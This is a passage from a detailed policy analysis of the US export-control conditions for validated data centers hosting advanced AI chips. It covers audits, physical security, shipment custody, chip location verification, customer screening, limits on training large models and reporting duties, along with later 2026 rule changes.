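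The paragraph gives no reason for the six-month threshold. The period may reflect how quickly a leading model loses its value, or how long a company might need to notice unusual traffic. Either would be a reasonable basis, but the appropriate number would change as models and monitoring improve.

### How this compares with RAND's advice

The best-known study of model weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. It describes 38 ways an attacker could obtain weights. It sorts attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states when they make a theft a top priority, and proposes a security level to defend against each group.

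In Supplement No. 10, BIS required close counterparts to four of RAND's recommendations, through paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 and the High baseline. These were hardening the interfaces to a model, running an insider threat program, building several layers of defense and hiring outside experts to attack the system. BIS did not adopt two others. RAND recommended reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them, whereas BIS regulated how companies kept each copy and whom they admitted without limiting either number. RAND also recommended confidential computing, which encrypts data even while a chip is working on it, but Supplement No. 10 does not mention it.

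RAND's measures and the security conditions are most alike on output rates. RAND listed physical limits on the bandwidth between the model weights and the outside world among the measures for stopping the strongest attackers. But paragraph 15 allowed any kind of limit, including a software setting that an intruder with administrator rights could change.

The similarity does not prove that BIS drew on RAND. Supplement No. 10 cites NIST, the NSA, CISA and the Defense Department but not RAND, and nothing else in the regulation suggests RAND's influence. BIS could have taken the ideas of hardening interfaces and isolating stored weights from the NSA's guidance, which also recommends them.

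A more basic difference is that RAND asked what would stop each kind of attacker, while BIS mostly asked whether the company had the controls on a list. A 3PAO can confirm that a data center has logs, guards and a red team without learning whether they would stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND thought that defending against the most capable states would take years of further investment, and nothing in paragraph 14 or 15 suggests that BIS expected a foreign cloud company to be able to do so by January 2026.

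### From gap assessment to audit

The Mumbai company would have started by deciding what the audit covered. The hall in Nairobi and the 60,000 chips obviously belong in it, as do the computers that control the chips, which might be in India, and the contractor's laptops that connect to those computers. Leaving out a connected system makes the audit cheaper, but an intruder who takes over that system can still reach the chips.

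The next step would have been a gap assessment, in which the company or a consultant compares existing practice with the 418 controls and lists what is missing. Because four companies shared the site, someone also had to assign each control to one of them. The landlord would have handled fire protection and power, the security firm the guards, and the operator most of the accounts, software and logs. The Mumbai company would have kept responsibility for policies and the budget. As the applicant, it would also have been responsible to BIS if the landlord missed an inspection.

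Fixing the gaps would have taken the longest. Writing a policy takes days, but building a security operations center or replacing an access system can take many months. During this time the company would also have set the values that each control leaves open, such as how often to test the building's defenses.

The 3PAO would then have tested the controls and written its attestation. FedRAMP High requires independent assessors, so the firm that helped close the gaps should not also have assessed the result. This mattered to customers of Coalfire, which offered both advisory and assessment work.

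It is unclear what the audit covered each year. Paragraph 14 required annual attestation of compliance with all the NIST requirements, but FedRAMP marks only some of its controls for yearly assessment, including account management but not the rules on how information flows between systems. A 3PAO could have retested all 418 controls or, as under FedRAMP, tested the marked ones and relied on earlier results for the rest. The second option would have been much cheaper.

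Failing a control was more serious for an NVEU holder than for a provider under FedRAMP, which let the provider keep its status while it worked through a list of fixes with set dates. An NVEU holder had to tell BIS whenever it did not meet a requirement, and Supplement No. 10 set no period for repairs.

BIS did not set a fee or a duration for the audit. The company and its assessor agree on the price, and according to Elevate Consult, a consultancy, FedRAMP decided in February 2026 not to publish prices in its marketplace. The only fixed date is the compliance deadline of 15 January 2026, one year after the rule appeared. A company approved in July 2025 would have had about six months to meet it. It is not clear whether the first attestation was due on that date or within a year of it.

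The supply of auditors could also have been a problem. Only 3PAOs with a completed High certification qualified, a smaller group than FedRAMP's full list. Coalfire was one of the largest, with 114 assessed products on FedRAMP's marketplace since 2015. Such firms would have been auditing foreign data centers alongside their usual American customers, and many applicants would have wanted audits in the same few months before the deadline. Elevate Consult also reports that FedRAMP now requires 3PAOs to complete a minimum number of assessments to keep their recognition, which could force small firms out of the program.

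### FedRAMP changes its rules

FedRAMP was rebuilding its program while the status of the diffusion rule was uncertain. During 2025 it tested a new route called 20x, which relies more on measurable evidence from a provider's systems and less on long written plans. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June 2026 that 20x was no longer just a pilot and would take applications from August. It also introduced a set of Consolidated Rules, which took effect on 4 July 2026. Most of these rules become mandatory for providers on the older route on 1 January 2027.

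Paragraph 14 uses outdated FedRAMP terms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that Low, Moderate and High are now Classes B, C and D, with a new Class A for providers working toward a higher one. A 3PAO is now an "independent assessor", and an authorization is now a "certification" because many people had mistaken the old term for a government-wide acceptance of risk. In August 2026, Supplement No. 10 still required FedRAMP High and a 3PAO, though a company could have easily translated the terms.

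A change to the contents of FedRAMP High would have mattered more. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* reports that the program removed most of the values it used to set for the blanks in NIST's controls and now expects providers to choose their own. Providers are supposed to compete on quality, and a federal agency can compare their choices before it buys, but an NVEU holder had no such buyer. If BIS had kept the rule, the holder could have chosen weaker values and still met a standard "consistent with" FedRAMP High, without any change to BIS's regulation. FedRAMP's new rules also replaced the dated lists of fixes with a list of weaknesses that the provider accepts.

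FedRAMP is also closing the old route and will take no new applications under it after 11 June 2027, although existing certifications will last until at least the end of 2028. It scheduled the new route to open for Classes B and C on 31 August 2026, but when it announced that date in June, the pilot for Class D had not yet begun. Class D is the top class, which BIS had made its minimum for every validated data center. A temporary way for some providers to get certified without an agency sponsor also covers only Classes B and C.

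## Protecting the building and the chips

Supplement No. 10 also set conditions to keep the chips from being stolen, opened up, sent to the wrong country or sold second-hand. Those in paragraphs 14(c) to 14(f) had a January 2026 compliance date, and those in paragraphs 16 and 17 would have applied from May 2025. The yearly outside audit covered only the NIST controls, such as the one for guards at entrances, so auditors did not have to check these conditions. BIS could check them itself because every applicant agreed to on-site reviews.

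### Seizure, tampering and the threat analysis

The Code of Federal Regulations required an NVEU holder to have "procedures in place to address and prevent seizure of chips". In Nairobi, an armed gang could seize the chips, but so could a court enforcing a tax claim, a landlord who locks the hall over unpaid rent, or the bank that financed the purchase. The Mumbai company could have signed contracts in which the landlord gave up any right to hold a tenant's equipment and the bank agreed to sell repossessed chips only to buyers that US rules allow.

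A contract does not stop a government from seizing the chips. The company could encrypt its drives and wipe them remotely to protect customers' data and models, but a seized H100 would work just as well in another server. It would lose its value only if it needed regular outside permission to keep running, and Supplement No. 10 did not require such chips. Preventing seizure by the Kenyan state therefore depended mostly on having chosen a country that was unlikely to take the chips.

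The company also had to have software and hardware that "detect and defeat tampering". A numbered seal on a server case detects tampering, as does a switch that raises an alarm when someone lifts the lid. Defeating tampering is harder, and the usual method is a chip that loads only internal software signed by its maker. The owner of a data center cannot add this protection later, so it has to buy chips and servers that already have it.

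Paragraph 14(e) required a plan based on several layers of defense and a review of threat, vulnerability, probability and consequence. If the concern is that a technician might secretly sell servers, for example, the threat is a reseller with Chinese customers and enough cash to bribe him. The vulnerability might be a loading dock that no camera covers. Hardly anyone has the data to estimate the probability. At $25,000 per chip, the consequence is a loss of about $200,000 for each eight-chip server, plus whatever harm the buyers do with the chips.

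BIS did not say what level of risk was too high, and the company did its own assessment. For the Defense Department's secure rooms, an official from outside the project weighs the threat against the cost and decides what protection to add.

### Three sections of a standard for secret rooms

For the building, BIS borrowed requirements from the Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), usually called UFC 4-010-05. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a room for intelligence that a Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to. Ordinary Secret and Top Secret papers do not need one. BIS gave no edition, but its section numbers fit only the 2023 text, because section 3-4 of the canceled *UFC 4-010-05* (2013) stops at 3-4.5.

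| Section cited | Subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 3-4.4.1 | Variations in perimeter walls | Builders may depart from the suggested wall drawings, for example by using heavier studs in a tall wall |
| 3-4.6.10 | Emergency exit doors | No handle or lock on the outside, an approved deadbolt, and an alarm that is on at all hours and sounds at the door |
| 3-4.17.3 | Intrusion detection | Alarms whenever the space is empty, with sensors on doors and roof hatches and motion sensors inside |

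For walls, BIS cites Section 3-4.4.1, which mostly explains that the drawings in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), the specification behind the Defense Department's standard, are only suggestions. Read literally, the condition therefore sets no standard for walls. The actual rule is in the parent section, 3-4.4, which BIS did not cite. It requires walls to be solid and permanent, have sealed edges, and run from the structural floor to the underside of the floor or roof above. BIS may have meant to cite all of 3-4.4 and given the wrong number. A careful company would have built to 3-4.4 anyway, which is easy in a concrete or brick building because existing walls of that kind qualify.

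The section on emergency exits also applies the standard's general rules for perimeter doors, so the doors must be solid, have no glass, and have hinges that cannot be taken apart from outside. BIS did not cite the section on the main entrance, so these rules covered the fire exits but not the front door. The omission is understandable, because guards already had to stand at entrances, and someone could more easily carry a server out unseen through a fire exit at the back.

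The alarm section applies "when not occupied", so a data hall staffed day and night would have needed little more than the sensors on its emergency exits. The subsections are more demanding, and it is unclear whether BIS meant to include them. One requires installers to follow UL 2050, a standard whose text is available only to firms involved in US national industrial security. An alarm company in Nairobi, for example, is unlikely to have access to it. Another requires an accrediting official to approve the alarm plans, but an NVEU data center had no such official.

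BIS left out most of the document, citing parts of only three of the 22 numbered topics on detailed design. It omitted soundproofing, shielding against stray radio signals from equipment, the rules for ceilings and floors, and the whole accreditation process. It also omitted the rule that, outside the United States, American companies using American citizens must do the general construction, with exceptions on military sites. Few data centers in Tier 2 countries could have met that requirement.

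Most of these omissions make sense. Soundproofing protects conversations, and people don't hold secret meetings in noisy data halls. The standard also bans cameras inside the room, but a hall full of expensive, portable hardware should have them. Leaving out the rule on ducts is harder to defend. In a secure room, any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches (about 25 by 25 centimeters) normally needs bars or a grille, and data halls often move air through much larger openings.

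### No windows, and guards within 15 minutes

BIS was stricter about windows than the Department of Defense standard it borrowed from. The Department discourages windows but accepts sealed ones that block the view and the sound, with alarms if they are less than 18 feet (5.5 meters) above the ground. BIS allowed no windows in "server core areas". It did not explain whether the ban covered interior windows, such as the glass panels through which some operators show visitors the machines.

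The company also needed either a guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter intrusion detection system, such as sensors on the fence, "with a 15-minute response time". The time limit most naturally applies only to the detection system. If so, the patrol had no deadline for reaching an intruder, and one guard per shift might have been enough, since BIS set no minimum number.

The 15-minute response time probably comes from the rules for classified documents. The Code of Federal Regulations requires responders to arrive within 15 minutes if an alarm protects a safe holding Top Secret documents. For rooms with Secret material, a checklist in STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026) allows 30 minutes. In both cases, inspections can replace the alarm, every two hours for Top Secret and every four for Secret. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICS 705-1* requires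 a SCIF abroad to have at least one further layer of security around it, because the threat there is greater.

If a crew of thieves needed three minutes to unplug each server and load it onto a truck, they would take five servers in 15 minutes. Those servers would contain 40 H100s, worth about $1 million. That is less than 0.1% of the Mumbai company's 60,000 chips and far too few to train a leading model. Many more chips could go missing on the way to the building.

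### From the factory to Nairobi

In *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. It may move anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China through Southeast Asian ports in three months.

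Paragraph 16 made the buyer responsible for its chips from the moment they shipped. At eight chips per server, the Mumbai company's order is 7,500 servers. With the chip supplier, it had to write a shipment security plan and then carry it out:

1. Choose "validated" shipping companies. BIS pointed to no list of these, so the buyer and the supplier would presumably have vetted them.
2. Keep a chain of custody, meaning a signed record of who held each crate and when, from the factory through every airport and warehouse to the hall in Nairobi.
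3. Protect the crates against theft and tampering, for example with numbered seals and trackers.
4. Inspect and count everything on arrival. Checking labels is not enough if smugglers relabel chips. The company could instead switch on each server and ask the chips to prove their identity electronically, which recent models can do.
5. Report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days.

The 30 days are generous, and BIS did not specify whether they ran from the theft or from its discovery. If they ran from discovery, and a crate vanished on the first day of a journey but the company noticed only at the count 20 days later, BIS might not have heard until day 50. By then the chips could have been running in China for weeks. The company also had to report "anomalies" in transit, but the paragraph requiring this sets no number of days.

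These steps protect an honest buyer from thieves, but they do much less when the buyer is the smuggler, as in the method Grunewald describes, or when the seller is dishonest. In March 2026, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If the supplier helps write the shipment plan, a corrupt employee there knows the plan's weak points.

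### Getting rid of old chips

An H100 loses most of its resale value within a few years, but its TPP does not change. Paragraph 17 therefore required "verifiable" procedures for wiping and disposing of chips at the end of their life, and these procedures had to ensure that old chips did not help anyone exceed a cap. For example, if the Mumbai company sold 2,000 used H100s to a Nairobi start-up, their combined TPP would be 31.6 million, more than the 26.9 million that one buyer could take in a year under the small-order exception.

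Wiping is easier than disposal because the chip's main memory empties when the power goes off, leaving only the drives and the small permanent memories elsewhere in the server to wipe. To dispose of a chip verifiably, the company could shred it in front of a witness, film the shredding, and match the chip's serial number to the inventory behind the twice-yearly reports to BIS. Broken chips need the same care, because a repair shop may be able to fix them. Chips can also leave the building as warranty returns, and their paperwork should show that they reached the manufacturer.

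### Finding a chip by the speed of light

Counting chips shows where they were on the day of the count. On the application form, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested "ping times to nearby secure servers" as proof of location, a check that can be repeated at any hour. A ping is a short message that a computer sends to time the reply.

The check works because no signal can travel faster than light. Transformer describes a version that uses "landmark" servers at known locations. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends the result back. The landmark confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and stops the clock.

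Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, or 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal has traveled at most 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 100 kilometers away. In general,

maximum distance in kilometers = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If the landmark server is in Nairobi, a reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is in Kenya, because the nearest border is more than 100 kilometers away. A reply in 4 milliseconds could also come from Tanzania or Uganda, but not from Somalia. A chip in Shenzhen, about 8,750 kilometers away, could not reply through fiber in under 87 milliseconds.

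The result is an upper limit, and several things loosen it:

- Signing takes time. If a chip needs at least 5 milliseconds to sign, the landmark can subtract 5, but every millisecond of uncertainty about that figure adds 100 kilometers.
- Radio signals through air travel about half as fast again as light in fiber. Against a smuggler with a microwave link, 1 millisecond means 150 kilometers, which reaches into Tanzania.
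- Internet traffic takes detours. If two Nairobi networks exchange traffic only in London, a round trip between them takes at least 136 milliseconds, so an honest chip across town looks farther away than a smuggled one in Shenzhen. A direct line to the landmark solves this.

Detours and slow equipment can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, and a slow one is a reason to investigate. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake a fast reply from any computer near the landmark. A simpler option for the thief would be to keep the chip offline. The landmark would then get no reply, as it would if the chip had broken, and the check would not show where the chip had gone.

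Location checking also does not show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented 1,000 H100s in Nairobi, the chips would pass every location check. BIS asked about location checking on the form but did not make it a condition in Supplement No. 10, so a company had to show that it could verify location but did not have to do so on any schedule.

### The Chip Security Act

Interest in location verification has continued after the NVEU. According to Transformer, the White House's AI Action Plan in July 2025 called for exploring it, and the method had been demonstrated on H100s by that September. Congress is now close to making it compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the requirement to the chips instead of the data center. According to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*, Commerce would have to require location verification on advanced chips before export.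 Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, reports that Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to impose this. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and that Commerce would study further safeguards.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. By November it was in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include it in the final text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still have to pass that text, but Congress has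 passed a defense bill every year for half a century. If the final text keeps the 180-day deadline and the president signs it in December, Commerce will have until around June 2027.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law makes the main technical objection in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, arguing that a built-in location feature gives hackers something new to attack. The risk depends heavily on the design. A tracker or remote off-switch in every chip would be a tempting target, but a delay check can use the identity feature the chips already have and reveals little beyond a rough distance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, makes the same privacy argument and adds that verification would let BIS approve more exports. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner notes that the bill's definition also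 includes physical checks, so a company that distrusts the software might be able to send inspectors instead.

### What an existing data center could add

| Condition | In a data center that already exists |
|---|---|
| Seizure plan, threat analysis, shipping plan, disposal procedure | Possible anywhere, at the cost of staff time and new contracts |
| Exit doors and alarms | Possible, one door at a time |
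| Tamper detection | Seals and switches are easy to add, but signed chip software has to come from the maker |
| Location checks | Possible with recent chips, a trusted server nearby and a direct line to it |
| No windows | Possible by walling them up |
| Solid walls up to the deck above | Already there in most concrete buildings, but a rebuild for a wire cage in a shared hall |
| 15-minute response | Possible with guards on site, otherwise dependent on the location |

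If BIS had meant to include 3-4.4, smaller applicants would have had trouble meeting it. Many companies rent a wire cage inside a hall they share with other customers, and a cage is not a solid wall that reaches the floor above. These companies would have needed a room of their own, which in a full building means moving out. The Mumbai company would have filled whole halls, so it could have used the building's own walls.

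Response time depends on where the site is. A security firm might reach a site on the edge of Nairobi in time, but a site beside a remote geothermal plant, chosen for its cheap power, would need its own response team around the clock. The running cost of that team would be small for a site with $1.5 billion worth of chips. Building work or hiring could fix every problem here except the risk that a government takes the chips. A company that took that risk seriously would have needed to choose a different country.

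## Customers, permitted uses and reports to the US government

Guards and alarms can't control what customers do with chips they rent over the internet, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on paragraphs 4 and 7 to 11 of Supplement No. 10. These paragraphs, which applied from May 2025, limited who could receive the chips, what customers could do with them and where the weights of the largest models could go. They also required regular reports.

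### Knowing the customer

An NVEU holder had to list its customers in its application and then send BIS a list of current customers twice a year. Universal holders did not have to send the twice-yearly list. The application requirement had an exception for cases where the law prohibited disclosure, but the reporting requirement had only the words "as appropriate", so a company whose local law protects customers' identities would have had to ask BIS what to do.

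Paragraph 11 also required the holder to carry out continuing "end user due diligence". BIS did not specify which documents to collect, how far to trace a customer's owners or whether small customers counted. Customers could range from a person renting one server for an afternoon to a company renting 10,000 chips for a year. A sensible approach for the Mumbai company would have been to check every customer's name against the US blacklists and ask only the largest customers about their owners and purposes.

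The regulation did not require the customer lists to include each customer's owners, location or use of computing power. BIS could have looked for names it recognized, but it could not have distinguished a hobbyist from a customer using half the data hall from the lists alone.

### Buying chips and renting them

Paragraph 4 prohibited the holder from transferring advanced chips, without BIS's permission, to:

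- any organization located or headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country
- anyone working for a party on the Entity List, the Treasury Department's main sanctions list or the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions lists
- anyone employed by a government body of Macau or a D:5 country, or who posed a high risk of diverting chips there

This added little because section 748.15 already required separate permission to pass chips to anyone else. It also most likely did not cover renting, which BIS then treated as a service outside the export rules.

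A Shanghai retailer could therefore have rented thousands of H100s from the Mumbai company to run a customer-service chatbot, though it could not have bought any. Paragraph 7 allowed customers of any nationality to use rented chips for inference (running a finished model), and BIS promised not to prohibit this unless it placed equivalent restrictions on data centers in the United States. Presumably BIS did not want foreign data centers to lose business that American ones could still take.

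### Weapons, foreign armies and repression

Paragraph 9 made the holder "responsible for ensuring" that its chips did not support three kinds of activity. The first was anything described in part 744 of the export regulations, which covers uses such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

The second was work for military and intelligence bodies in Macau or a D:5 country, or for any others that BIS named to the company as a risk. The Indian army was acceptable under this paragraph unless BIS objected. The restriction covered bodies "headquartered, or located in" the listed countries. Kenya sent troops into Somalia, a D:5 country, in 2011 and later placed them under the African Union's mission there. Read literally, paragraph 9 would have stopped the Mumbai company from serving a Kenyan unit in Somalia but not the army headquarters in Nairobi.

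The third prohibited use was anything that enabled human rights abuses or the repression of democracy. BIS gave censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" and abusive collection of genetic data as examples. The ban applied to customers from every country, including the United States.

Suppose a Kenyan ministry had rented chips from the Mumbai company to run face recognition on Nairobi's street cameras. The ministry could have used the system to find a robbery suspect under a court order or to identify people at a protest, and the company would have seen the same server load in either case. BIS did not define "arbitrary" or say whether "unlawful" meant unlawful under Kenyan, American or international law. Even if Kenya's parliament had legalized the surveillance of protesters, the company would still have had to decide whether it was arbitrary.

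In practice, the company could have asked government customers about their plans, banned abuses in its contracts and ended a contract if evidence of abuse emerged. "Ensuring" sets a higher standard, because it refers to the result rather than the effort. The paragraph gave BIS a reason to act against a company that knowingly served an abusive customer, but it offered little guidance to an honest company that had doubts about a customer.

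### Training the largest models

Paragraph 7 restricted the training of controlled models, which are unpublished models that take 10^26 operations or more to train. A holder needed BIS's permission to train one outside Tier 1, or to rent out chips for training one to a customer headquartered outside Tier 1. Because Nairobi is outside Tier 1, even an American developer could not have trained such a model there without permission. If the Mumbai company had also held an NVEU for France, which is in Tier 1, a French developer could have trained a controlled model at the French site without permission, but an Indian developer would have needed it.

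The ban covered training "in whole or in part", so splitting a run between Nairobi and Paris would not have avoided it. The ban also covered the holder's parents and subsidiaries.

Fine-tuning a controlled model could use up to 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained on 4 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 10^26, as much computing as it takes to train a controlled model from scratch. BIS did not specify whether successive rounds of fine-tuning counted together. If they did not, five rounds of 20% each could have used as many operations as the original training. The reference to "the original AI model" suggests a single allowance, and a careful company would have counted all rounds toward it.

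A customer could also add up to 2 × 10^25 operations of training to a published model, which was exempt, without producing a controlled model. If matching the best published model would take more than 8 × 10^25 operations, the allowance rose to a quarter of the computing needed to match it.

### Why a limit on chips was not enough

The NVEU ceiling limited how many chips a company could install, but not how long it could run them. In the first quarter of 2025 the ceiling allowed about 40,000 H100s. Each performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. Real training runs achieve only part of that, because chips wait for data and for each other. Assuming 35%:

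40,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 ≈ 1.38 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.38 × 10^19) ≈ 7.2 million seconds, or about 84 days.

The 35% is an assumption, but the conclusion does not depend on it. At 25% the run takes 117 days, and at 50% it takes 59. The same calculation gives these times for other quantities:

| Installation | H100s | Time to 10^26 operations at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders for one year | 1,699 | 5.4 years |
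| First NVEU ceiling, early 2025 | 40,002 | 84 days |
| A country's entire cap | 49,924 | 67 days |
| The Mumbai company's order | 60,000 | 56 days |
| Last NVEU ceiling, 2027 | 320,020 | 10 days |

BIS would have had to set the ceiling below about 9,200 H100s to make training a controlled model take more than a year. That is less than a quarter of its starting figure and too few for a large cloud business. A large data center would therefore have enough chips to train a controlled model within a year, so BIS had to restrict the training itself.

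A provider could have enforced this without reading its customers' files. At full speed, an H100 takes about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 14 million with 8-bit numbers. A customer that has used less than 14 million chip-hours, the equivalent of about 1,600 H100s running for a year, cannot have trained a controlled model there. The Mumbai company could therefore have ruled out nearly all its customers by checking their bills.

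It would have had to question the rest. Training normally keeps thousands of chips exchanging data, while inference usually runs on many small groups of chips, so network traffic can help distinguish the two. Training is harder to detect when a developer splits a run among several accounts, or among several providers that each see only their own share.

### Where the weights could go

Paragraph 8 let a holder keep controlled weights outside Tier 1 only at facilities that a Tier 1 company owned or operated. This narrowed the permission for inference, because a model cannot run without its weights. A customer in Nairobi could have rented the Mumbai company's chips to run a published model or a smaller private one. It could also have sent questions over the internet to an American developer's controlled model. But that developer could not have installed the model in the Mumbai company's data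 center, and no one could have used the fine-tuning allowance for controlled models there.

The words "owned or operated" left two ways around this. The Mumbai company could have hired an American firm to run the site, provided that firm obtained its own NVEU for Kenya, or rented a building from a Japanese landlord. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS treated owning a building and owning its chips as different roles, but paragraph 8 refers only to the "facilities". On a literal reading, a Japanese landlord whose staff never touched a server would have been enough, though BIS surely meant the company that controls the machines.

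Supplement No. 10 ends with an exemption for the intentional publication of weights, data or code. The exemption covered publishing a model, but probably not training one in Nairobi before publishing it, because paragraph 7 would still have applied while the weights were unpublished.

### Two reports, four dates

BIS required chip counts in two places, with different deadlines.

| | Section 748.15 | Paragraph 10 |
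|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | 15 January and 15 July | 1 February and 1 August |
| Chips | Those received under the authorization, with dates of receipt | All advanced chips of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries |
| Other contents | Current customers | Purchases, transfers and installations, plus chips lost, damaged, moved or resold |
| Period | The previous half-year | Not specified |
| Recipient | BIS | BIS "and other agencies", not named |

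If BIS intended two separate reports, the company only had the inconvenience of counting its chips twice within 17 days. If BIS intended one, the dates conflict, and filing everything by the earlier date might not have been enough. Paragraph 6 uses the paragraph 10 dates to measure how much of an American universal holder's computing power is abroad, which suggests that BIS wanted a count as of 1 February and 1 August. The safe course was therefore to file both reports.

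Paragraph 10 also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It required reporting of the chips installed at each site in all destinations "except" Macau, the D:5 countries and "countries not listed" in Tier 1. These exclusions leave only Tier 1, so that part of the report would have omitted the site in Nairobi, although a separate breakdown of total computing power did include Kenya. BIS is unlikely to have wanted site-by-site figures for France but not for Kenya.

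The reports would have been most useful for comparison with those of sellers. Sellers that shipped chips between foreign countries also had to report every six months, giving each buyer's name and the quantity and value of the goods. If a Taiwanese server maker had reported sending 7,500 servers to Nairobi and the Mumbai company had reported receiving 7,480, BIS would have known to ask about the missing 20, which held 160 chips. Some might have been in transit when the half-year ended. Matching figures would not have proved that the chips were still in Nairobi, because a dishonest company could keep reporting servers it had sold.

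The customer lists had a larger gap. A report due on 15 July covered January to June, but it had to name "current" customers, which could mean only those the company had when it wrote the report. A customer that rented 40,000 H100s from 20 January to 14 April would have had the 84 days needed to train a controlled model, yet it might not have appeared in either the January or the July report that year.

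### Self-reporting, records and inspections

Paragraph 11 required the holder to notify BIS "if, at any time, any requirements have not been met". It set no deadline and made no exception for small failures, so the holder had to report a broken alarm sensor as well as a customer secretly training a controlled model. BIS could also review the holder's five years of records on site and audit the facilities.

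A company that met its duty to report that a customer had trained a controlled model could have lost its authorization. If it hid the training run and BIS later found out, it would have been in worse trouble. BIS's general enforcement policy treats voluntary disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty, but a notice required by regulation is hard to call voluntary. Supplement No. 10 did not itself promise leniency, though such a promise might have made companies more willing to report.

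If a company had not reported honestly, BIS would have had to rely on the company's records. Billing data could show that one customer had used 30 million chip-hours, but only if the company had kept the data and BIS knew to ask for it.

### January 2026: selling chips to China

On 15 January 2026, a year after the diffusion rule appeared, BIS published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China. BIS now considers license applications case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the chips ship from the United States and the seller makes several certifications. Total sales of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half its US sales, measured in TPP.

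The certifications include customer screening. The seller must:

- confirm that no military, intelligence, weapons or Entity List user will receive the chips or gain remote access to them
- obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and give it to BIS
- list the intended customers for rented computing power that are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent there
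- verify that a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on weights trained on them to users missing from the license without BIS's permission

The seller is responsible to BIS for all of this, although the buyer has the information. Under the NVEU, the data center itself made the commitments and opened its records to review. An American chip company can ask a cloud provider in Shenzhen for its procedures but has no obvious way to check whether the provider follows them. BIS plans to confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

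The seller's list also dates from the license application, and the rule does not require twice-yearly updates. A customer that signs up a month after the license is granted therefore need not be on any list, though the buyer's promise about weights still covers that customer.

The rules differ more on training. The January rule has no computing threshold, so a private Chinese company with a license may train a model of any size on its H200s. The NVEU conditions would have prevented an Indian company from doing the same in Nairobi with chips of equal TPP. BIS's goal had by then changed to selling American chips without reducing supply to American customers, and most of the other certifications concern that goal.

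### November 2026: renting chips to Chinese companies

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centers there began renting computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the November 2026 rule, which also formally ended the NVEU. Anyone who sells or transfers advanced chips abroad now needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies that are based in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Up to 758 H100s fall within that limit. According to Holland & Knight, connected sites that operate as a single pool count together. BIS reviews license applications case by case.

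The limit is much lower than it would need to be to prevent the largest training runs. At 35% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS also wants to prevent these customers from running advanced models, so inference counts toward the limit, unlike under the NVEU. The one exemption is for systems that recommend products or content, provided the customer uses the computing power for nothing else and the exporter or data center files a report. The Shanghai retailer could still rent 5,000 H100s to recommend shoes to its shoppers, but it could now use no more than 758 for its chatbot.

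Sellers, data centers and foreign chip factories all have to check customers. According to the National Law Review, a seller that needs no license must keep records of how the data center checks its customers' ownership and warn the buyer that a license may be needed later. If the data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, must apply for a license. Data centers already doing so on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to apply.

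Law firms differ on what follows if a data center refuses to identify its customers. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that the seller knows the chips are for a restricted use. In an enforcement case, that presumption would leave the seller to prove that it did not know. The National Law Review article and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describe a refusal as a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. Under either reading, a seller should not ship without the information or a license, because "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability.

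The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote access. The NVEU conditions were less open to legal challenge because companies accepted them in exchange for chips.

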